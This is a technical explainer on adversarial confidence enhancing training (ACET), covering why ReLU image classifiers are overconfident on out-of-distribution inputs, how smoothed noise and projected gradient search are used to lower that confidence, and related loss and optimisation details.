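# Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET): training a classifier to stay uncertain in a whole neighbourhood of out-of-distribution noise

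## Why classifiers are confident on inputs unlike anything they were trained on

Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) trains image classifiers to remain uncertain about images that belong to none of their classes. At each training step, it takes a noise image, searches a small box around it for the input on which the classifier is most confident, and trains the classifier to be uncertain at that input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) introduced the method and proved that a large family of neural networks becomes almost certain of its predictions far from the data.

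### Confidence and its uses

A classifier for K classes takes an input x, which for an image is the list of its pixel values, and computes K numbers f_1(x), ..., f_K(x) called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / (exp(f_1(x)) + ... + exp(f_K(x)))

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With K classes, the confidence is at least 1/K because the probabilities sum to 1. It depends only on the gaps between logits, since a constant added to all of them cancels in the softmax. For two classes whose logits differ by d, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), so a gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 5 already gives 0.993.

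Softmax has no output for "none of these". A digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe must still divide a total probability of 1 among the ten digits, and the closest it can come to abstaining is to give each digit 0.1. The shoe is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it belongs to none of the classes. In-distribution inputs are the kind of data the classifier learned to sort into classes.

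A deployed system can act on a classifier's prediction when its confidence is above some threshold and use a fallback otherwise. Hein and colleagues give the examples of a diagnosis system that passes the case to a human doctor and a self-driving car that relies on other, redundant sensors. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed thresholding the softmax confidence as a baseline detector for OOD inputs, which needs no extra training. Thresholding only works if confidence is low on inputs that nobody anticipated.

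### Networks made of affine pieces

Many classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), as the nonlinearity in their hidden layers. A ReLU unit is on when it passes its input through unchanged and off when it outputs zero. For all inputs that share an on/off pattern, each layer only computes weighted sums and adds constants, and composing such layers again gives weighted sums plus constants. The logits for these inputs are therefore an affine function f(x) = Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and vector a.

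A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on/off patterns, so it has finitely many affine pieces. The inputs that share a pattern satisfy N linear inequalities, one per unit, so they fill a polytope, which is a convex region with flat faces and may extend to infinity. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) lists the layers this description covers: fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU (which has a small slope where ReLU is zero), plus max and average pooling. This includes most image classifiers of the period.

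A toy network shows what the pieces do. It has a single number x as input, two classes and two hidden units. The second logit is always 0, and the first is

f_1(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5 · max(0, x − 1) − 0.5

Suppose all the training data lie between 0 and 1. In that range the first logit equals x − 0.5, so the classifier switches class at x = 0.5 and its confidence never exceeds 0.62. For every x above 1, both units are on and the first logit equals 0.5x. At x = 10 the logits differ by 5 and the confidence is 0.993. At x = 20 they differ by 10 and the confidence is 0.99995, higher than at any training point.

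### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues shows that this nearly always happens. Suppose that in every region the matrix V has no two identical rows. Then for almost every input x (all but a set of volume zero) and every ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that the network gives class k a probability of at least 1 − ε at the scaled input αx. This probability goes to 1 as α goes to infinity.

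The proof uses the ray from the origin through x. Each region is convex, so the ray cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays in it.

Inside that last region the logit of class k at αx is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V and the angle brackets denote the inner product. Each logit is thus a straight line in α with slope ⟨v_k, x⟩. Let k* be the class with the steepest slope. Two slopes tie only if x lies on the hyperplane ⟨v_k − v_l, x⟩ = 0, and since the rows differ, this hyperplane has volume zero, hence the "almost every" in the statement. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(f_k*) gives

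confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α⟨v_l − v_k*, x⟩ + a_l − a_k*)), summed over all l other than k*

Every inner product in the sum is negative, so as α grows, every exponent goes to −∞, the sum goes to 0 and the confidence goes to 1. The constants a_l only affect how large α must be before the confidence is close to 1.

The theorem needs its condition on the rows, which the toy network violates to the left of 0. Both hidden units are off there, so the logits stay at −0.5 and 0, and the two rows of V (here just two slopes) are both zero. The confidence stays at 0.62 however far one goes. Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate it, unless its output were constant anyway. They add that nobody knows how to enforce a violation in training. A violation would also exempt only the points in that one region from the theorem.

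The proof relies on ReLU networks being piecewise affine, but many newer networks use smooth activations such as GELU, which approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted small GELU networks to the curve x² and tested them far outside the training range. In 14 of 15 trained networks, the output grew without bound in both directions because different hidden units dominate the output on each side. These were regression networks with one input, so the evidence for image classifiers is indirect, but it gives no reason to expect smooth activations to solve the problem.

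Layer normalisation might limit confidence far from the training data. It divides a layer's values by their spread for each input, so the network is no longer piecewise affine. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded everywhere. In a classifier, bounded logits would keep the confidence below 1, though not necessarily close to 1/K.

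### Why a temperature does not help

A popular fix is to divide all logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) combined temperatures of up to 1000 with a small change to the input. For a network trained on the ten-class photograph set CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of genuine test images, this reduced the share of photographs from outside the dataset that were also accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

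Far from the data it only buys distance. If the logit gap along a ray is 0.5α, the temperature turns it into 0.5α/T, and the same confidence arrives at an α that is T times larger:

| α | Logit gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5001 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.501 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.502 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.99995 |

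Lowering the threshold along with the confidences also fails, even though everything near the data now has confidence close to 0.5. When T is large compared with the logits, the softmax probability of class k is roughly (1/K)(1 + (f_k − m)/T), where m is the average logit. Ranking inputs by confidence then amounts to ranking them by how far the top logit exceeds the average, and this gap also grows linearly along the ray. For any fixed T, a sufficiently distant input therefore receives higher confidence than every genuine one. Hein and colleagues point out that the combined method has a further problem, because it changes the input in the direction that increases confidence. They conclude that no processing of the softmax scores can identify these inputs, and that a ReLU network cannot avoid high confidence on them without a change of architecture.

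### A classifier that does become uncertain

Overconfidence far away is not a property of classifiers as such. Radial basis function (RBF) networks build their logits from bumps centred on the N training points x_1, ..., x_N:

f_k(x) = Σ_l c_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from all training points, every bump is close to zero, so all logits are close to zero and the softmax is close to uniform. Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives a sufficient distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their coefficients c. If r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)), then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.64 is enough to keep every probability between 0.09 and 0.11.

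Hein and colleagues describe finding a class of neural networks with a comparable guarantee as a very important open problem. Later work found such networks, including the joint classifier in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021). ACET leaves the architecture unchanged and does not provide such a guarantee. Hein told CVPR Daily, a newsletter of the conference where he presented the work, that the asymptotic problem persists with ACET.

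### Measuring confidence on foreign inputs

Three metrics recur in the experiments on ACET. Mean maximal confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a set of inputs. It should be low on OOD inputs, and cannot fall below 1/K for K classes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass.

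Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.99 on ten in-distribution images, 0.80 on nine and 0.50 on one, and confidences of 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20 on four OOD images. The MMC is 0.88 on the in-distribution images and 0.55 on the OOD ones. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the in-distribution image has higher confidence than the OOD image. This holds for 10 pairs with the OOD image at 0.90, 19 with the one at 0.70, and 20 with each of the other two, so the AUROC is 69/80, or 0.86. Accepting 19 of the 20 in-distribution images requires a threshold of 0.80. One of the four OOD images is above that threshold, so the false positive rate is 25%.

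Random guessing achieves an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, OOD inputs tend to get higher confidence than in-distribution inputs, and at 0 they always do. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can be good even when the confidences on OOD inputs are far too high. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.97 for a CIFAR-10 network against Gaussian noise, although its mean confidence on the noise was still 77%. This network is adequate for a user who tunes the confidence threshold on that noise, but it misleads one who takes the 77% at face value.

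### Images live in a box

Theorem 3.1 relies on scaling an input without limit, which is impossible for images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, every image lies in the box [0, 1]^d, where d is the number of pixel values. Multiplying an image by α > 1 makes it brighter, and an image whose brightest pixel is 0.8 leaves the box once α exceeds 1.25. The regions where confidence approaches 1 may all lie outside the box.

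Other kinds of data are not confined to such a box. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict disease stages from a brain scan and a date, which can increase without limit. They extend the theorem to inputs in which only some coordinates grow, by treating the contribution of the others as an additional constant in the first layer. The rows of V must then differ in the columns for the growing coordinates, which is a slightly stronger condition than in the original theorem. The effect appears in their synthetic and real data within a few years of the training period.

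For images, the evidence has to come from measurements, and these show that classifiers are overconfident inside the box too. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise to a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found a mean confidence of 91%. The network used GELU activations, so Theorem 3.1 would not have covered it even without the box. The normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues had an MMC of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. Confidence on individual images can be higher still. The *Supplement to “Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions”* shows a greyscale CIFAR-10 photograph that the group's MNIST classifier labels a 2 with 99.6% confidence.

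With two classes, a logit gap of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993. Ordinary training lowers its loss by producing such gaps on the training images, but the loss has no term for any other input. The behaviour of the network's affine pieces elsewhere in the input box is therefore a by-product of fitting the training images.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers can instead become less confident as inputs grow less familiar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions across eight datasets with different kinds of shift, such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. The further an evaluation set was from the training data, the closer the average prediction came to the best constant guess, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in training. With balanced classes, that is the uniform distribution, the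 desired prediction for unfamiliar inputs. In the networks examined, these inputs produced signals that shrank from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominated the output.

These results do not contradict the theorem, because Kang and colleagues tested ordinary and corrupted data, not inputs scaled towards infinity. They do suggest that the typical OOD image is a milder problem than one would expect from the theorem alone. But Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to mislead the network. An average over a test set is also little guide to the network's highest confidence in the neighbourhood of each image, which is what ACET tries to reduce.

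### Training against the worst case

The tool for this comes from work on a neighbouring problem, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier assign it to the wrong class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence, known as adversarial training, as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

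Here θ stands for the network's weights, E for the average over training images x with labels y, L for the classification loss, and S for the set of permitted changes. A common choice of S is the l-infinity ball of radius ε, which permits any change that moves no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the permitted change that raises the current network's loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Neither problem has a known exact solution for deep networks, so in practice the inner one is approximated with a few dozen gradient steps, followed by an ordinary training step on the result. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier that kept above 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks, and a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 46%. ACET uses the same two-level structure, but its inner search starts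 from noise images, which have no correct label, and maximises the classifier's confidence.

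## The training loss and the noise images

To lower a classifier's confidence on foreign inputs, Hein and colleagues added a term to its training loss that penalises confidence on noise. They had also considered using a generative model, a network that estimates how probable an input is, so that a system could distrust improbable inputs. They thought this less promising because such models had turned out to rate foreign images as highly probable too.

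### Low confidence at the noise images

The simpler form of the method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), penalises confidence only at the noise images themselves. It minimises

(1/N) Σ_i L_CE(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ E[L_out(f, Z)]

The sum runs over the N training images x_i with labels y_i. L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_y(x), which is 0 when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Z is a random noise image, E is the average over all noise images that the recipe can produce, and λ sets the weight of the noise term. The loss on a noise image z is

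L_out(f, z) = max over k of log p_k(z)

The maximal log-confidence is the logarithm of the confidence. It is 0 for a fully certain prediction and reaches its minimum of −log K, or −2.30 for ten classes, when all K classes get the same probability.

Training estimates the average over all noise images from samples, since the average itself can't be computed. Each training step takes a batch of B labelled images and adds λB noise images, rounded up. Averaging the losses over this larger batch gives the noise term λ times the weight of the classification term. Hein and colleagues set λ = 1, so half of each larger batch is noise. Outlier Exposure, which other researchers developed at the same time, uses a similar scheme with real images instead of noise.

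### Low confidence in a whole neighbourhood

CEDA constrains the classifier only at the noise images that training draws. Hein and colleagues expected that lowering confidence across all the noise might take too many samples, and they found that CEDA classifiers were still highly confident close to noise images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of uses for adversarial robustness, similarly explains that ACET uses an inner maximum because a finite sample is an inefficient approximation of the average over the out-distribution, the source of OOD training inputs.

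Random samples can miss the worst case badly, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a two-class classifier takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 pixel values. Its two logits are equal at some noise image, and raising any pixel value by 1 changes the logit gap by 0.01, up for some pixels and down for others. Each pixel value can move by at most 0.3.

If each of the 3072 values moves by a random amount in this range, most of the effects cancel. The gap has a standard deviation of 0.01 · 0.3 · √(3072/3), or about 0.1, and a gap of that size corresponds to a confidence of 0.52. If each value moves by the full 0.3 in the direction that widens the gap, the gap grows to 0.01 · 0.3 · 3072, or about 9.2, and the confidence is 0.9999. This worst case is 96 standard deviations from the typical random change, so more random noise would practically never reveal it.

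ACET therefore replaces the loss at the noise image with the largest loss in a ball around it:

(1/N) Σ_i L_CE(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ E[ max over u with ‖u − Z‖_∞ ≤ ε of L_out(f, u) ]

The condition ‖u − Z‖_∞ ≤ ε restricts u to the l-infinity ball of radius ε around the noise image Z, and setting ε = 0 gives CEDA. The objective of Hein and colleagues allows other distance measures, but they used this one with ε = 0.3 on all datasets, so a pixel value of 0.5 can move anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. A low maximum means that confidence is low in the entire ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds an approximate maximum by taking a series of small gradient steps that stay within the ball.

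The section that introduces the method is titled "Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training", but its text uses "enhancing". Later papers use both forms.

### How to make the noise

Hein and colleagues start half the noise images from training images with randomly permuted pixels, and the other half from uniform noise, with each pixel value drawn independently between 0 and 1. Permuting an image destroys its shapes but keeps its pixel values, so a permuted MNIST digit is still mostly black with scattered white, whereas uniform noise averages mid-grey. The uniform noise doesn't depend on the training set and is equally likely to fall anywhere in the input box.

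Both kinds of noise look like the static on an untuned television because neighbouring pixels are unrelated, whereas in photographs they tend to be similar. The next step is therefore a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights fall off with distance along a bell curve whose standard deviation σ lies between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels. The filter suppresses rapid changes from pixel to pixel and leaves soft blotches, which gives the noise more of what Hein and colleagues call low-frequency structure. Without it, a network could probably keep the noise term low by reacting only to sharp variation between neighbouring pixels, which would do little to lower its confidence on smoother inputs.

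Averaging also reduces the contrast. For independent pixels, a Gaussian filter multiplies the standard deviation of the pixel values by roughly 1/(2√π · σ). Uniform noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.29, which falls to about 0.08 at σ = 1 and 0.03 at σ = 2.5, so the result is close to plain grey. A final rescaling stretches each image's values back to the full range from 0 to 1.

Hein and colleagues also describe a variant with weaker smoothing, where σ is between 0.25 and 1.25, so that the noise contains both fine and coarse patterns. In this variant, they restore the contrast by passing each pixel value v through the curve 1/(1 + exp(−γ(v − 0.5))), with γ between 5 and 30. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.62 at γ = 5 and 0.95 at γ = 30. They draw new values of σ and γ for each batch.

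ACET uses no knowledge of the out-of-distribution images on which the classifier will be tested. Hein and colleagues call this approach agnostic, and contrast it with earlier methods that tuned their parameters separately for each test dataset or trained on one of the test datasets.

### Overlap with real images, and the meaning of λ

If the noise contained real images, the noise term would train the classifier to be uncertain about inputs it should recognise. Hein and colleagues assume that this practically never happens. Uniform noise can in principle produce any image, including a perfect handwritten seven, but the probability that it produces any digit at all is zero or close to it.

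ACET requires a little more, because the whole ball around a noise image should be free of real images. A digit image with 600 black pixels can lie in the ball of radius 0.3 around an unsmoothed uniform noise image only if the noise has a value of at most 0.3 at all 600 positions. The probability of this is 0.3^600, or about 10^−314. Smoothing raises this probability because it correlates neighbouring pixels, but the examples that Hein and colleagues show don't resemble digits or photographs, even after the search has altered them.

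Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, provide a probabilistic model that describes what happens when the assumption fails. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of real and out-distribution images at an input x, and let q_k be the share of class k among the real images there. If every class is equally likely for an out-distribution image, the correct probability for class k is

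p_k(x) = (p_in(x) · q_k + λ · p_out(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x))

λ is the assumed ratio of out-distribution to in-distribution inputs. With λ = 1, the two are assumed to be equally common. Where p_out is zero, the formula returns the ordinary class probabilities. Where the two densities are equal, even a perfectly clear image of one of ten classes gets a probability of only 0.55 at λ = 1, and 0.33 at λ = 3. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the lower confidence doesn't reduce accuracy. Meinke and Hein write that λ should in principle depend on how harmful overconfident predictions are, but they set it to 1.

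In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), Augustin, Meinke and Hein trained ACET classifiers with unrelated photographs in place of noise and found that real overlap produces this loss of confidence. They measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. On validation images for CIFAR-10, which also consists of photographs, the error was 31.5%, against 4.8% for a normally trained classifier. On house numbers, which are much easier to tell apart from the outlier photographs, it was 0.9%. Augustin and colleagues explain that a classifier trained on equal numbers of in-distribution and outlier images is underconfident when it sees only in-distribution ones, and that this matters less when the two are easy to separate. A temperature of 0.35, which raises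 confidence, reduced the CIFAR-10 error to 6.7%. The problem should be smaller with the original ACET, because smoothed noise is much less like photographs.

### Two losses for low confidence

Augustin and colleagues also changed the loss on the out-distribution. In place of maximal log-confidence, they used the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction:

L_uni(f, z) = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(z)

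One can think of this as giving each noise image a random label and applying the ordinary classification loss. Meinke and Hein note that averaging over all classes gives the same expected loss as random labels but with less variance.

Uniform output minimises both losses. Augustin and colleagues consider the difference rather small and call both versions ACET, but in their experience maximal log-confidence is more difficult to optimise. The gradients suggest why. Since log p_l equals f_l minus the logarithm of the sum of all exponentiated logits, its derivative with respect to f_k is 1 − p_k if k = l and −p_k otherwise. This gives:

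- For maximal log-confidence, the derivative is 1 − p_t for the top class t, and −p_k for every other class k.
- For cross-entropy to uniform, the derivative is p_k − 1/K for every class k.

A training step moves the logits against the gradient, so both losses push the top logit down. The strength of the push differs greatly. For three classes with logits (g, 0, 0), the derivatives for the top class are:

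| g | Confidence | Maximal log-confidence | Cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.664 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.213 | 0.454 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.653 |
| 10 | 0.99991 | 0.00009 | 0.667 |

At g = 10 the classifier is almost certain about a noise image. Training has to correct this mistake, but maximal log-confidence has almost no gradient there. The gradient of cross-entropy to uniform is over 7,000 times larger. The weak gradient of maximal log-confidence is a likely reason for the difficulty that Augustin and colleagues report. The inner search makes the problem worse by supplying the inputs with the highest confidence. A network at the start of training usually has small logit gaps, for which the gradient is still strong, which may be why the original loss worked for Hein and colleagues.

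The reverse holds near uniform output, where cross-entropy to uniform flattens smoothly towards its minimum. The derivative of maximal log-confidence stays at about 0.66 for whichever class has the highest confidence, and switches to another class as soon as that class overtakes it, so gradient steps of a fixed size tend to overshoot the minimum.

The losses also respond differently to overlap. The blended probability of 0.55 for a clear image with equal densities is the optimum for cross-entropy to uniform. The original loss uses maximal log-confidence instead, so the total loss at a real image whose label is certain is (λ · p_out − p_in) · log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The best p is 1 if p_in exceeds λ · p_out and 1/K if it is smaller. The optimum therefore switches abruptly from certainty to uniformity, whereas it changes gradually with cross-entropy to uniform.

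In ACET, the loss on the out-distribution also determines which input the inner search looks for. Maximising maximal log-confidence is the same as maximising confidence. Maximising cross-entropy to uniform is not, once there are more than two classes, because this loss also becomes large when any single class has a probability close to zero. Two predictions for three classes illustrate this:

| Class probabilities | Confidence | Cross-entropy to uniform |
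|---|---|---|
| 0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001 | 0.4995 | 2.77 |
| 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | 0.787 | 1.57 |

A search that maximises cross-entropy to uniform would select the input with confidence 0.4995, where the classifier has only ruled out one class, over the one with confidence 0.787. Training would then correct an input that is not the most confident one in the ball.

The mismatch becomes harmless as the loss approaches its minimum. For a given confidence, cross-entropy to uniform is smallest when the remaining classes share the rest of the probability equally, as in the second row of the table. So if the loss stays below 1.57 throughout a ball, the confidence stays below 0.787 throughout it. As the bound on the loss falls to log 3 (about 1.10), the minimum possible loss, the bound on the confidence falls to 1/3.

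## Searching the ball for the most confident input

In the two-class example above, an input with confidence 0.9999 lay within 0.3 of a noise image on which the classifier was perfectly undecided. When the logit gap is linear in the pixels, a short formula gives the worst case. Write the gap at an input u as w·u + b, where w holds the difference between the two classes' weights at each pixel. Moving pixel i by at most ε changes the gap by at most ε|w_i|, and these changes add up:

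largest gap in the ball around z = |w·z + b| + ε‖w‖_1

Here ‖w‖_1, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values |w_i|. In the example every |w_i| is 0.01, so the norm is 30.7 and ε‖w‖_1 is the gap of 9.2 found above. If class 1 is ahead at z or the two classes are tied, the input z + ε·sign(w) reaches this maximum. Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 reduces the gap only slightly. A uniformly random pixel value can then move by 0.255 on average instead of the full ε, which still leaves a gap of 7.8 and a confidence of 0.9996.

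CEDA, which trains on the noise images alone, barely penalises such a classifier. Its loss depends only on the gap w·z + b, which for unsmoothed uniform noise typically stays within about 0.16 of zero if its average is zero. The confidence is then at most 0.54, so the loss is already close to its minimum. ACET's loss also contains ε‖w‖_1. To keep confidence below 0.55 in the whole ball, the average |w_i| would have to fall from 0.01 to about 0.0002.

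A linear classifier with such small weights would be nearly useless on real images too, since it uses the same w everywhere. A ReLU network has a different affine function in each region, so it can be flat around noise and steep around digits. But CEDA's loss doesn't force it to be flat between the noise images. Training on real outlier images doesn't solve this either. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* reports that if training used only the outlier photographs themselves, a search in a small ball around an outlier photograph again finds overconfident predictions.

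### One training step

A deep network has no such formula for its worst case, so ACET searches for it with PGD. With λ = 1, step size η and T search steps, one training step looks like this:

1. Draw B labelled images and make B noise images.
2. For each noise image z, set u = z and best = z.
3. Compute g, the gradient of L_out(f, u) with respect to the pixel values of u, with the weights held fixed.
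4. Replace u by u + η·sign(g).
5. Project u back into the allowed set: raise any pixel value below max(0, z_i − ε) to that limit, and lower any value above min(1, z_i + ε) to that limit.
6. If L_out(f, u) is larger than L_out(f, best), set best = u.
7. Repeat lines 3 to 6 until the search has taken T steps.
8. Average the classification loss on the labelled images and L_out(f, best) on the noise images, compute the gradient with respect to the weights with each best held fixed, and update the weights.

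Line 4 uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. In the linear example, a single step of size ε would land on the worst input. In a network the gradient changes along the way, so the search takes many small steps. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make the step size easier to set, since every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly η. Signs also suit maximal log-confidence because its gradient shrinks towards zero as confidence approaches 1, which would slow a search that used the raw gradient.

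Line 5 can treat each pixel separately. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that this gives the nearest allowed image, whether line 5 clips to the ball first or to the range from 0 to 1 first. With a Euclidean ball, the order generally affects the result.

Consider a pixel that starts at 0.98, with ε = 0.3 and η = 0.0075. Its allowed range is 0.68 to 1. Suppose that brightening it raises the confidence for the first four steps, after which changes elsewhere in the image reverse the sign of its gradient:

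| Step | Value before | Sign of gradient | Value after the move | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9800 | + | 0.9875 | 0.9875 |
| 2 | 0.9875 | + | 0.9950 | 0.9950 |
| 3 | 0.9950 | + | 1.0025 | 1.0000 |
| 4 | 1.0000 | + | 1.0075 | 1.0000 |
| 5 | 1.0000 | − | 0.9925 | 0.9925 |

If the sign stays negative for the remaining 35 of 40 steps, the pixel ends at 0.73, still short of its lower limit.

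### Step size, starting point and restarts

Hein and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.0075 on all datasets, which add up to 0.3, the radius of the ball. When a search with these settings starts at the noise image, a pixel can only reach the edge of the ball if its gradient has the same sign at all 40 steps. If five steps go the other way, the pixel ends 0.225 from its starting value. Such a search never leaves the ball, so the projection only needs to keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

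*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes a later ACET implementation with 40 steps of 2ε/41, or 0.0146 at ε = 0.3. A pixel that always moves in one direction reaches the edge at step 21 and stays there. One that goes the wrong way for nine steps can still reach the opposite edge in the other 31. The table compares these settings with those of Mądry and colleagues for ordinary adversarial training:

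| Training | ε | Steps | Step size | Longest possible path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 7 | 2/255 | 1.75ε |
| Hein and colleagues, all datasets | 0.3 | 40 | 0.0075 | ε |
| *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* | varies | 40 | 2ε/41 | 1.95ε |

Longer steps also make the search coarser. In the linear example, a step of 0.0075 changes the logit gap by up to 0.23, and a step of 0.0146 changes it by up to 0.45. Near a maximum, steps of a fixed size jump back and forth across it, so the last input may not be the most confident one. Both ACET implementations therefore use the most confident input found during the search.

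The starting point also matters. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the ball. This would work poorly with the original ACET step size, because a pixel that starts at one edge can get no further than the centre in 40 steps. Steps of 2ε/41 would carry it almost all the way across, but the implementation that uses them starts at the unaltered outlier image, as Meinke and Hein did when they retrained ACET to compare it with their own method.

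Hein and colleagues mention restarting the search a few times as an option. In ordinary adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues see no benefit in restarting within a batch, since each training image gets a new random start in later passes through the data. A noise image normally doesn't come back, but new noise images give the search new places to start.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, yet their losses were nearly the same, and none was much higher than the rest. This suggests that a single run may miss little, but those searches started from labelled images and raised the loss on a known correct class. On noise, any of several classes could reach the highest confidence, and a search can raise the confidence of one class when another could go higher.

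For example, a linear classifier with three classes might have logits of 0.1, 0 and 0 at a noise image. Within the ball, the first logit can change by at most 1 and the second by at most 5, through different pixels, while the third is constant. The first logit is slightly larger at the start, so the search raises it and lowers the second, ending at 1.1, −5 and 0 with a confidence of 0.75. If it had raised the second logit and lowered the first, it would have reached −0.9, 5 and 0, with a confidence of 0.99. More steps wouldn't help, because each one increases the first logit's lead over the others.

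A separate search for each of the K classes would find a better input but take K times as much computation. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* describes a search of this kind for ordinary adversarial training. For each wrong class, it runs a search that raises that class's score relative to the correct class's, and it then keeps the most successful result.

### Updating the weights at the input found

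Line 8 of the training step treats the input found by the search as a fixed image, although with slightly different weights the search would have ended somewhere else. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this. Let

φ(θ) = max over u in S of g(θ, u)

where θ stands for the weights, S for the ball and g for the loss. Suppose that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and u. If a single input u* attains the maximum, then

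∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, u*)

At a maximum inside the ball, a slight shift in u changes g only to second order, so the movement of u* doesn't affect the gradient. At a corner of the ball, as in the linear example, a small change in the weights normally doesn't move u* at all. In both cases, training doesn't have to differentiate through the 40 search steps.

This holds for the linear formula. If class 1 leads at z, the derivative of the largest gap with respect to w_i is z_i + ε·sign(w_i), which is the i-th pixel of u*. The derivative of w·u + b with u fixed at u* is the same.

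Ties are more troublesome. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that when several inputs attain the maximum, the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers φ, unless that gradient is zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. Cevher, a co-author, gives the simple case g = θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, where the maximum over δ is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ attains the maximum, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1. A step of size η against this gradient moves θ to −η and raises the maximum from 0 to η. The original proof had shown only that φ rises along the gradient, but at a kink φ can also rise in the opposite direction.

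The linear classifier has exactly such a tie whenever it is undecided at a noise image. The input z + ε·sign(w) favours class 1, and z − ε·sign(w) favours class 2 just as strongly. Suppose the search returns the first of these, and a weight step of size η follows the negative gradient of its logit gap. The largest gap in the ball, now in favour of class 2, changes by

η(Σ z_i² + 1 − ε² · 3072)

For uniform noise the sum is about 1,024 and the last term about 276, so the worst case gets worse. Batches should soften the effect, because if half the noise images end at class 1 and half at class 2, the contributions of the noise images themselves largely cancel. The remainder is proportional to ε·sign(w), which shrinks every weight.

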